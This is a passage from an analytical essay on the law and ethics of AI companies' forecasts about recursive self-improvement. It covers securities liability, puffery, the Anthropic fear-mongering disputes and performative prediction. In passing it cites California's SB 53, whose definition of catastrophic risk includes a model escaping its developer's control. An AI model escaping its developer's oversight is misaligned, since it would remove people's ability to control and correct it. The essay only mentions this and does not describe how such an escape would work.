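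Justice Antonin Scalia thought even this went too far. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, he argued that an opinion usually doesn't imply any particular amount of investigation, unless it comes from an expert, such as a jeweler valuing a ring. That exception might cover much of what an AI company says about AI.

### A prospectus that mentions 2028

Suppose a company going public writes in its prospectus, "We believe our AI could build its successor by 2028." Investors could easily show that the subject is material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. If such an AI would double the company's value, even a 5% chance of it adds about 5% to what the company is worth.

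It is less clear whose belief counts. In *We Believe*, Sale and Langevoort (2016) ask who the "we" is in a sentence like this, since a corporation can't think. Philosophers disagree about group belief, but a court would probably start with the executives and directors who approved the prospectus. If all of them sincerely believe the sentence, the case depends on what they omitted.

The company may have left out that nobody there made a forecast. The chief executive suggested 2028 because it felt right, and the others agreed. This resembles the company that never consulted a lawyer, because a date suggests that somebody worked it out. The company could reply that, unlike checking a contract, predicting when AI will build its successor has no established method, so investors should expect only the judgment of informed people. That reply is reasonable, but it would fail if the sentence began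 "Based on our internal forecasts", because the company would have stated something untrue.

A second possibility is that most of the research staff disagree. A researcher who thinks there is a 15% chance by 2028 still agrees that it could happen, so the omission matters much more if most of them think there is practically no chance. That would reverse Kagan's example, with the senior experts opposed and perhaps one junior colleague in favor. Investors will assume that a company's statements about its own AI reflect the views of the people who build it. The directors might answer that they heard the objections and had good reasons to overrule them. The law firm Haynes Boone warns in *Omnicare* (2015) that how a company resolves and records internal disagreement may be critical if a suit reaches discovery, when the parties must hand over documents. If the directors never asked the staff, investors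 would do better to complain about that, because it is a fact about how the company formed its opinion.

Finally, the company may have an internal study that contradicts the sentence. The closest real case is *Tongue v. Sanofi*, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided in 2016. Sanofi, a drug company, told investors that it expected US regulators to approve a drug called Lemtrada on schedule. It didn't tell them that the regulators had repeatedly called its trial design a "major concern". Some investors held rights that would pay out if the drug won approval by a deadline. Those rights lost more than half their value when the regulators published their objections. The regulators eventually approved the drug, but too late for the rights to pay out.

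The investors still lost. Hunton's *Applying Omnicare* explains that the regulators had also said that a very large treatment effect might overcome their concerns, and the effect was large. Sanofi's optimism therefore didn't seriously conflict with what it knew. The judges added that the offering documents contained many caveats, and that the investors were sophisticated and knew that drug companies and regulators discuss problems during trials.

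By that reasoning, our company could safely omit a study that puts the chance at 20%, because 20% is compatible with "could". The omission would be riskier if the study were the company's only one and concluded that the company's methods can't give AI the judgment to do research. If the company had five studies and four supported the sentence, a court might see the fifth as the kind of conflicting evidence investors expect behind any opinion.

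We can't predict the outcome with much confidence, because an investor can't infer from any established practice how much work lies behind a forecast of this kind. *Supreme Court’s Omnicare Decision Muddies Section 11 Opinion Liability Standards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) predicted this sort of problem when it called the test "amorphous". The verb may matter as much as the evidence, since all three omissions would be harder to defend if the company had written "will probably" instead of "could".

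### Vague claims and careful warnings

Judges call a claim "puffery" when it is so vague or boastful that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2024 a New York judge dismissed a suit against Elon Musk by investors in the cryptocurrency Dogecoin, ruling that his statements about it being the future currency of Earth were puffery. "Our AI will change everything" would almost certainly be puffery too. "Our AI will build its successor by 2028" is much less likely to qualify, because it specifies an event and a date.

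The puffery rule gives companies a legal reason to replace a date with "in the coming years". It also rests on the assumption that vague enthusiasm doesn't influence reasonable investors, which most advertisers would dispute.

Specific warnings offer another defence. Under a doctrine developed by judges, a forecast accompanied by such warnings "bespeaks caution" and isn't misleading. Donald Trump's company sold bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City, saying it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The casino went bankrupt in 1991. In 1993 an appeals court dismissed the bondholders' suit because the prospectus had warned that the casino was unfinished, had no history of earnings and might not be able to pay.

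Warning about a possible danger doesn't protect a company that knows the danger already exists. In 1996, a New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a ditch when you know the Grand Canyon is one foot away. A company couldn't rely on the warning "our research may take longer than expected" if its researchers had already told it that the project had failed.

Congress added a stronger protection in 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company isn't liable to private investors for a statement that it identifies as forward-looking and accompanies with meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, it isn't liable unless investors prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Because either condition is enough, several appeals courts have concluded that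 meaningful warnings protect even a speaker who knew the statement was false or misleading. The law also creates no duty to update a forecast, so a company can stay silent when its timeline gets longer.

Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbor, along with companies that don't yet file regular public reports, so it doesn't protect our invented prospectus. The company could still argue that its warnings protect it under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says the doctrine covers private companies as well as public ones, and Securities Law Blog confirms that it extends to the documents for an initial offering.

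The law professor Amanda Rose has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that, because of the exclusion, management makes almost no public projections in connection with initial offerings, and that this hurts the investors the exclusion should protect. The exclusion may also explain part of the difference in tone between an AI company's S-1 and its leaders' essays.

The safe harbor may not cover every forecast about AI, even after a company has gone public. Congress defined forward-looking statements mainly as financial projections, management's plans for future operations, and the assumptions behind them. A company that says "We plan to have our AI build its successor by 2028" is describing its own plans. If it says "AI systems will build their successors by 2028," it is making a prediction about the whole industry, and to be protected it might have to show that its own plans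 depend on that prediction. A claim about how much code AI writes today isn't forward-looking.

### Blog posts and prospectuses

Section 11 covers only registration statements. Investors misled by a blog post would normally use the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities, whether the company is public or private. They must prove that the speaker intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless about it.

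| | Prospectus for an initial offering | Blog post before the company goes public | Blog post afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 (no proof of intent needed) | Yes | No | No |
| Rule 10b-5 (proof of intent or recklessness needed) | Yes | Yes, if connected with buying or selling securities | Yes, on the same condition |
| Statutory safe harbor | No | No | Usually, for forward-looking statements |
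| "Bespeaks caution" defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kagan's reasoning about opinions also applies beyond prospectuses. The Second Circuit applied it to Rule 10b-5 in *Sanofi*, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did the same in *City of Dearborn Heights Act 345 Police & Fire Retirement System* (2017), which Justia summarizes. But Kagan relied partly on the formality of registration statements, which investors don't expect to contain off-the-cuff judgments. A court may decide that readers expect less of a blog post. A long research report with charts and footnotes would fall somewhere in between.

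Rule 10b-5 prohibits half-truths but doesn't require companies to volunteer information. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. He tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. A company that publishes nothing is like the silent child, while one that publishes its three best measurements out of ten resembles the child who mentions dessert, though investors would still have to show that they took the three as typical.

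Other rules restrict publicity before an offering, and the SEC can treat a post that stirs up interest in a company's shares as an illegal early offer. Rule 163A protects many statements a company makes more than 30 days before filing, if they meet conditions such as not mentioning the offering. Anthropic published its June report on recursive self-improvement 144 days before its public filing. It had submitted a confidential draft three days before the report, but that draft doesn't count as a filing under the rule. The rule doesn't protect against fraud claims.

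Long-range forecasts can also outlast the deadlines for suing. Investors have at most three years after an offering to sue under Section 11 and at most five years after a violation to sue under Rule 10b-5. If a company writes in a 2026 prospectus that something will happen by 2032, both deadlines will pass before the forecast can fail. Investors could sue earlier if they learned that the forecast had no basis, but people rarely investigate the basis of a forecast that hasn't failed yet.

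### Whether anybody has to know

Rule 10b-5 requires a guilty state of mind, so investors have to show who had it. An executive who sincerely believes her forecast of 2028 can still have that state of mind if she knows that the facts she left out will give investors a false impression. Proving it is harder when one employee writes the forecast and another knows why it is misleading. Suppose a communications director writes "by 2028" in good faith, unaware of a study on a researcher's laptop that rules out that date. Neither of them has deceived anyone, even though together they know enough to see that the forecast is misleading.

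In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to pool employees' knowledge in this way. It considers what was known by the officials who made, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. The researcher's knowledge wouldn't count against the company unless she had contributed to the forecast. It might count if she had sent the director the figures but withheld the study.

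The Seventh Circuit was slightly more generous to investors in *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008). Tellabs had told investors that demand for its main product was strong when it was falling. Judge Richard Posner wrote that investors can sometimes show that a company meant to deceive them without naming the person responsible. For example, if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, someone senior enough to know the truth must have approved the announcement. But Posner also rejected pooling, because a junior employee's mistake can end up in an executive's statement without either of them intending to deceive. A forecast can drift in much the same way as colleagues edit it.

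The Second Circuit quoted the General Motors example a few months later in *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex*. Investors in bonds backed by loans on mobile homes said the lender had hidden its careless lending. The judges agreed that investors can sue a company without identifying a guilty employee, but they still required facts strongly suggesting that someone whose intent counts as the company's had acted with the required intent. These investors' complaint failed because they hadn't pointed to any report or data that would have shown such a person the statements were wrong.

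The three courts differ mostly in how much investors have to know before they see the company's documents. In the Fifth Circuit, they need to connect a guilty mind to particular people involved in the statement, while in the other two a sufficiently glaring falsehood can make up for missing names. A forecast about 2028 will seldom be as glaringly false as a claim to have sold a million SUVs that never existed, so the difference between the courts would probably matter little to our communications director.

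The Second Circuit confirmed in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) that knowledge among lower-level employees isn't enough to establish securities fraud by a company. Some employees knew that a brand of surgical gown had failed quality tests, but the investors couldn't connect that knowledge to senior executives' statements about the gowns. Omnicare itself won a separate suit over internal audits on similar grounds. The trial judge found that the investors hadn't shown that any of the executives they sued knew the audit results, or that the company had a duty to disclose them.

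The First Circuit did pool employees' knowledge in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about a bank that hadn't reported large cash withdrawals. It approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, reasoning that companies divide up their knowledge and shouldn't escape responsibility that way. This reasoning has some force for forecasts, because a company that keeps its researchers away from the people who write its announcements is safer under Rule 10b-5 than one that lets them talk, unless a court decides that the separation was itself reckless. The separation wouldn't help under Section 11, which doesn't require proof of intent.

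### Lawsuits over AI claims

Regulators have brought a series of cases over "AI washing", which means exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 Delphia, an investment adviser, agreed to pay the SEC $225,000. It had told clients that it fed their data into AI that helped choose investments, but it had never built that capability. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors. Presto had said that its AI removed the need for people to take orders, when people were still helping with most of them.

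In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was practically zero and workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The alleged conduct is very similar to Posner's example of the million SUVs.

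These cases are about what a product did at the time, which investigators can check. None tests a sincere belief about what AI will do in several years. A suit that Apple shareholders filed in June 2025 comes closer. They alleged that Apple had misled them about how soon a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, would be ready. When Apple presented the new features in June 2024, they claimed, it had no working prototype and couldn't reasonably have believed that the features would be ready for its next phones. Apple's executives need not have been lying for this argument to succeed, since a forecast made without a prototype could mislead in the way Kagan described. In August 2025 Tesla shareholders sued, alleging that the company and Musk had overstated Tesla's prospects and how well its self-driving taxis worked. Both suits concern products due within months. A forecast that AI will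 build its successor is harder to challenge, because nobody agrees on what a prototype would look like.

Mogilevich, Ho and Bee (2025), in *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, found at least 92 comments from SEC staff about AI disclosures in a sample going back to 2021. But Sherman and Lewin (2025) reported in *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* that companies still had no comprehensive guidance on what to disclose.

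Donahue (2026) warns companies about an "AI roadmap" that doesn't match their budget, staffing or contracts, and this mismatch would be useful to look for in AI forecasts. For example, a company might tell investors its AI will replace its researchers by 2028 while it signs five-year contracts with hundreds of new ones. Its plans would be evidence of what its managers really expect, and lawyers could demand to see them.

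### People who don't buy shares

Most people who read an AI company's forecast have no claim under any of these rules. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court limited private suits under Rule 10b-5 to people who bought or sold securities. A student who gives up programming because a company predicted that AI would soon do it all can't sue under that rule, nor can a voter who supports a law because of the same prediction.

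Consumer law protects customers mainly from misleading claims about products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, which is in some ways a stricter standard than the one Kagan sets for opinions. In 2024, it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC would find it much harder to apply that standard to an essay about the future of AI that doesn't advertise anything.

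Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, but an executive who tells officials what she honestly expects hasn't done so, even if she gives them the most alarming date in her range. The First Amendment would also make a general ban on misleading forecasts difficult. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have military medals, so even some deliberate lies have constitutional protection.

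California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It goes a little further than securities law because it covers statements to the public whether or not anyone bought shares. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would protect many sincere forecasts. It also defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as mass casualties or a model escaping its developer's control, so it may not cover a company that exaggerates how soon AI will build its successor.

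## Whether speaking for effect can be justified

The law largely allows an executive to give the public the most alarming date she honestly thinks possible, so whether she should is mostly a moral question. The best argument in her favour is that she may be right about the danger. If she expects AI to design its own successors within a few years and thinks governments need to prepare, a forecast that nobody notices does no good. Someone who smells smoke in a crowded theatre warns people before listing its harmless causes. The argument also applies to benefits, since someone who expects AI to cure diseases has good reason to want funders to listen.

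### Schneider's double bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. He said that as a scientist he was bound to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but that as a human being he also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. That required public support, which in turn required media coverage, so he said scientists had to offer frightening scenarios and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

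His critics usually left out that last sentence. In 1996 one of them, Julian Simon, went further and misquoted Schneider in the American Physical Society's newsletter as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Simon admitted the mistake to the editor after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the newsletter that he had been complaining about sound bites, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means. He added that his critics ignored his two remedies. He wanted scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write at every length from editorials to books so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them.

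The missing sentence changes the meaning of the quotation, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because a scientist who hardly mentions her doubts isn't being both effective and honest. Schneider later gave a more helpful explanation, that by "being honest" he meant covering all the caveats in depth, which nobody gets enough airtime to do. But a short statement can still be candid, since "I think there's about a one in three chance" takes only a few seconds to say. Being heard therefore conflicts much less with being candid than with being complete.

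AI companies also have less excuse than Schneider. He depended on journalists to reach the public, whereas a company can publish a document of any length on its own website. Anthropic's June report came close to his second remedy by putting caveats in footnotes, but these helped only careful readers.

Speaking for effect can also mean sounding less alarmed. RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, discussed the argument that scientists play down the worst cases because they think people act only when they have hope. It called this a "reverse double ethical bind" and cited research suggesting that fear is a poor way to get people to work on long-term problems. An executive who amplifies a warning to make people act therefore has to be right about both the danger and how people will react.

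### Fear and Anthropic

Jack Clark spoke about his own fears in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. He recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find "true creatures". He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because he could see AI systems starting to design their successors, "albeit in a very early form".

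Clark was careful about recursive self-improvement, saying that AI was not yet improving itself, only improving parts of the next AI with increasing autonomy. He was less careful about self-awareness. He wrote in a preamble that his argument didn't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware, but in the speech he called them "increasingly self-aware" and said of the pile of clothes, "I am sure it is coming to life." By Schneider's standard, the creature metaphor conveys urgency but not uncertainty, because in the story the light is already on and the people who disagree just want to go back to sleep.

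The day after Clark published the speech, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, replied to one of Clark's posts. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

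Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". It also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make law for the whole country.

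A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

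The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted this law to crush startups, but a weaker answer to the charge of fear-mongering, because a company can profit from fear in other ways. Still, Sacks's post didn't show that Clark was faking his fear or that the fear was unreasonable. Clark had also been open about wanting to influence policy, so listeners could take that aim into account. He said that a public debate could lead to "far more drastic policy changes" than a debate among elites, and that a crisis would give politicians cover for ambitious measures. He also urged the public to demand evidence from AI companies, saying "Force us to share economic data", although a company can share such data voluntarily.

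In 2026 the accusations came from a competitor, OpenAI, after Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations because the model could find security flaws. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter for $100 million. That April Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was built on "fear", "restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, rejected that description and said OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic.

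Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reported the memo and recalled that Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman had just asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. The column condemned the attack but questioned what de-escalation would mean if the danger was real. One possible answer is to state the danger as a probability and give reasons, which lets people check the claim without playing the danger down.

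Nearly everyone in these exchanges had something to gain. Sacks was defending his administration's policy, Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Altman was selling a rival product. If having an interest disqualified a speaker, we would have to ignore the people making the accusations as well as the people they accused.

### Objections and replies

Listeners can't correct for an exaggeration they don't know about. If an executive puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2030 at 30% but leads officials to believe it is 60%, they will plan around odds twice as high as her own estimate. If she thinks a 30% chance already justifies a moratorium, she should argue for that and let them disagree. Schneider similarly thought that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, but that "what to do" is a choice about values, and that scientists should tell their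 audiences so.

Her defenders can reply that officials already discount what companies say. Suppose they start at 5% and move only halfway toward any figure they hear from a company. If she candidly conveys 30%, they end up at 17.5%. To bring them to 30%, she has to sound as if she believes 55%. This wouldn't count as strategic amplification, because the officials' estimate ends up no higher than hers, and they are better informed than if she had been candid.

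This is the best case for speaking for effect, but it works only if everyone discounts by the same amount. An official who trusts her completely will end up at 55%, while one who ignores her will stay at 5%, so her most trusting listeners will be the most misled. She would also have to sound more extreme as her listeners learned to discount more. Saying that her estimate is 55% would be a lie, so she would have to create that impression by choosing and arranging true statements. The paltering experiments showed that people who discover this resent it almost as much as lying.

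Another objection is that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The usual reply is that most justified warnings are false alarms. If preparing for a disaster costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. A warning about a 10% chance is then easily justified, even though nine out of ten such warnings will be false alarms. This reply is correct, but it applies only to speakers who made it clear that they meant 10%. Listeners who thought disaster was likely will feel fooled when it doesn't happen.

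A false alarm also harms others besides the company that raised it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, wrote that failed expectations in biotechnology had sometimes badly damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries. If one AI company's warning proves wrong, officials may pay less attention to another company, or to an academic with nothing to sell. That gives each company a reason to warn more strongly than is good for everyone.

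Anthropic's credibility suffered before its main forecasts could be proved wrong. In *What if Anthropic is Right?*, Siegler (2026) observed in August that many people had become certain that most or all of the company's positions on AI were purely self-serving. When Anthropic stopped short of fully endorsing open models, they assumed it was protecting its business. Siegler thought people had stopped asking the obvious question of whether the company was right. If it is, the suspicion harms everyone, including those who were right to notice the self-interest.

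The third complaint is that a company profits from the attention its warnings attract. Anthropic has used the danger of AI in its advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial about asking "hard questions". The advertisement indicates that the company thinks voicing its worries can help its brand.

A rule against profitable warnings would silence many of the people who know most. An electrician who tells you your wiring is dangerous will earn money if you believe her, but you would still want the warning, along with a second opinion. The same goes for an AI company, which should expect people to demand more evidence from it than from an academic who makes the same claim.

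Unlike the electrician, who didn't install the wiring, an AI company is helping to create what it warns about, and it could do something besides warn. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) made this sort of accusation. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had already given the company's answer, which was that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. That may justify continuing to build, but it doesn't justify leaving people with an inflated forecast.

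### Forecasts that help make themselves true

An exaggerated forecast about a technology, unlike one about rain, can make the predicted outcome arrive sooner by attracting money and engineers. Clark hinted at this in his speech when he said he expected AI to keep improving "as long as we give it the resources it needs", a condition that a forecast helps to meet if it attracts investment. He added that AI laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training and would spend hundreds of billions the next.

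Sociologists of expectations study how people use claims about the future, rather than whether the claims are right. Nerlich (2017) explains that describing a future in a certain way can lead people to act, for example by investing, in ways that bring that future about. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. A company may start by saying that a technology is possible and end up feeling obliged to build it because its rivals believed the promise too. If Zvi Mowshowitz reads its S-1 correctly, Anthropic thinks it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, so it seems to have reached that stage.

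High expectations can attract funding, but they can't remove every technical obstacle. Brown and Michael studied hopes of transplanting animal organs into people. Enthusiasm could fund the research, but it couldn't stop the human body from rejecting pig tissue. Likewise, investors can buy an AI company more chips without making it possible to train good research judgment.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) model forecasts of this kind mathematically. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performatively stable if it is still the best prediction for the outcomes it brings about. In their simplest case, a coin's chance of landing heads shifts in proportion to the prediction.

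A similar formula works for an AI forecast. Suppose a company announces that recursive self-improvement by 2030 has probability *a*, everybody believes it, and the investment that follows makes the true probability

*p* = 0.1 + 0.5*a*.

The announcement is accurate only if *p* = *a*. Solving *a* = 0.1 + 0.5*a* gives *a* = 0.2, so 20% is the only self-consistent forecast.

| Company announces | True probability afterwards | Error in the announcement |
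|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5 points too low |
| 20% | 20% | None |
| 40% | 30% | 10 points too high |
| 80% | 50% | 30 points too high |

If the company announces 40%, it raises the true probability from 20% to 30%. The company can then point to faster progress as evidence that it was right, but its listeners still overestimate the probability by 10 percentage points. An investor who pays $40 for a stake that will be worth $100 if the forecast comes true, and nothing otherwise, loses $10 on average.

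The company could correct itself by announcing the new true figure. If it announced 30%, the true figure would fall to 25%, and if it then announced 25%, the true figure would fall to 22.5%. Each correction would halve the remaining distance to 20%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated correction settles under certain conditions, one of which is that predictions don't influence outcomes too strongly. But the effects of the first announcement may not wear off. Once investors have paid for the data centres, the true figure may stay at 30% whatever the company says next.

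The coefficient of *a* determines how much of an exaggeration comes true. With *p* = 0.02 + 0.9*a*, the self-consistent forecast is still 20%, but announcing 40% raises the true probability to 38%, so an executive who exaggerated this way would look like an excellent forecaster.

Warnings can also make a disaster less likely, because people who hear them take precautions. Suppose the chance of a disaster is *p* = 0.3 − 0.5*a*, where *a* is the announced chance. The self-consistent forecast is again 20%. If a company announces 40%, the chance falls to 10%, so the exaggeration makes people safer but the forecast less accurate. If the disaster doesn't happen, critics will call the warning a false alarm and the company will say it worked, and one case can't settle which is right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, gives the medical example of predicting a disease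 to prevent it, and treats accuracy and influence as separate aims.

A forecast of recursive self-improvement can speed up AI development by attracting investors and also slow it by prompting regulators to act. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Caring about the truth when you can change it

Publishing a good estimate can make it wrong. Under the first formula, if a company announces 10%, the true figure becomes 15%. A forecaster who cares about the truth should announce 20%, the figure she will still believe after everyone has heard it.

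Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that self-consistent forecasts, which remain accurate after publication, can still exist. Perdomo shows that a computer can find such forecasts efficiently by making many predictions and observing the outcomes. A company can't learn its formula for recursive self-improvement forecasts that way, because there will be at most one first occurrence to observe.

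Perdomo also shows that a self-consistent forecast may not be desirable. There may also be more than one. Suppose investors will pay for enormous data centres only if a company announces that an event has a probability of at least 50%. The true probability is 60% with the data centres and 10% without them, so announcing either figure would be accurate. The company can't use accuracy to choose between them, because its forecast determines which probability is true.

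An executive who announces only "60%" in this situation is being accurate, but her listeners may think that recursive self-improvement is coming whether or not they invest. It would be more candid to say "10% if investment stays where it is, and 60% if investors give us what we are asking for." Investors could then see that the forecast depends partly on them, and everyone could see that there is still a decision to make and that the 60% is partly a request for money.

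We can apply the test for indifference to truth here too, by asking whether the executive would stop saying 60% if she learned that the data centres would make no difference. If so, she cares whether her forecast is true, even though she also wants it to come true. If not, she can't defend saying 60% on the grounds that she hopes to make it come true.

### What different remedies would fix

People have suggested several ways to make forecasts more candid, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

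| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full forecast distribution | People mistake an early date for the expected one | Nobody can check that the company believes it |
| Record staff dissent | People assume that the whole company agrees | Staff may all share the same mistake |
| Put caveats beside headline figures | Readers remember the figure and miss the caveat | Results the company never published |
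| Score past forecasts | Companies push dates back without saying so | Distant forecasts, and forecasts that change the outcome |
| Outside review | Companies publish only their best results | Reviewers need the company's permission to see anything |

The easiest remedy is to publish the distribution, since an early, a middle and a late date fit in one sentence. A better version would also give each date a probability and explain how the probabilities depend on investment and regulation.

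Recording dissent would help most when a chief executive and the research staff disagree. A company could publish the middle half of its researchers' estimates next to its official forecast, with a short explanation of the main disagreement. The company would have to let researchers answer anonymously, since few would want to be blamed for harming a share sale. Recording dissent would also show when a committee has approved a forecast that none of its members believes.

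Moving a caveat takes almost no effort, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Anthropic could have added a few words of warning to the eightfold figure in its opening. But moving caveats doesn't help when a company leaves out a measurement altogether. Only a reviewer with access to the company's records can find such omissions, and METR's experience with redactions at Anthropic suggests that even then the public may not see the best evidence.

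Scoring sounds the most objective, but it can reward a company for announcing a forecast it doesn't believe when the forecast affects the outcome. A common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecast can't affect the outcome, a forecaster does best on average by announcing what she believes. But under the formula *p* = 0.1 + 0.5*a*, where *p* is the true chance and *a* is the announced probability, the average score is 0.1 + 0.3*a*. The accurate forecast of 20% gets 0.16, while an announcement of 0% gets 0.10. A company that wanted the best score would announce that recursive self-improvement was impossible, knowing that this would discourage investors and make the outcome easier to predict, even though the true chance would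 still be 10%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is general. When forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report usually isn't what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close as we like to a self-consistent one, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. They also proved that no such rule exists for questions with more than two possible outcomes. The result therefore covers "Will it happen by 2030?" but not "In which year will it happen?", which makes a full forecast distribution harder to score than a forecast about a single date.

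The flaw matters less when a forecast has little influence. With *p* = 0.19 + 0.05*a*, the accurate forecast is again 20%, and the one with the best average Brier score is about 18%. Most companies' forecasts probably have effects closer to this example than to the first, so scoring them is still worthwhile. The exceptions are the few companies whose announcements move large amounts of money, which are also the ones people most want to score.

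None of the five remedies deals with timing. A company could publish a complete distribution, with every dissent and caveat, and still time it for the week when investors are deciding. It could rule that out by publishing its forecasts on fixed dates, whether or not they had changed. According to Axios, Anthropic has promised monthly reports on how AI is changing work, and more detail about how much AI is speeding up its own research. Anthropic could also publish its forecast of recursive self-improvement monthly.
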